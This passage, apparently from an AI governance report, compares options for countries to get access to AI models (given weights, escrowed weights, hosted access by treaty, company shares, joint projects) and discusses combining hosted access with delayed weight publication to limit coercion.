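| Weights for selected governments | Nobody, reliably | Yes, before each transfer | Partly, through inspections | A secure data centre | If the giver keeps delivering |
| Weights held by a third party | Whoever controls the deposit, until its release | Yes, until release | Only while the model is hosted | A data centre after release | Only while deposits continue |
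| Hosted access by treaty | Provider or its government | Yes | Yes | An internet connection | If the treaty covers later models |
| Shares in AI companies | Home government, by seizing them | Partly, through limits on who may buy | Doesn't apply | None | Profits may grow, but shares include no model |
| Joint project | Whoever controls its votes or data centres | Yes | Yes | Members may have to contribute some | Yes, for members |

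A country could combine some of these options. For example, it could use hosted models every day while their developer publishes each model's weights after 12 months. If the provider cut it off, the country could fall back on the newest published model, provided it had chips ready, and would lose 12 to 15 months of progress instead of the whole service. With a three-month delay, it would lose only three to six months. The shorter delay would protect the country better against coercion but give the provider less leverage to enforce a safety agreement.
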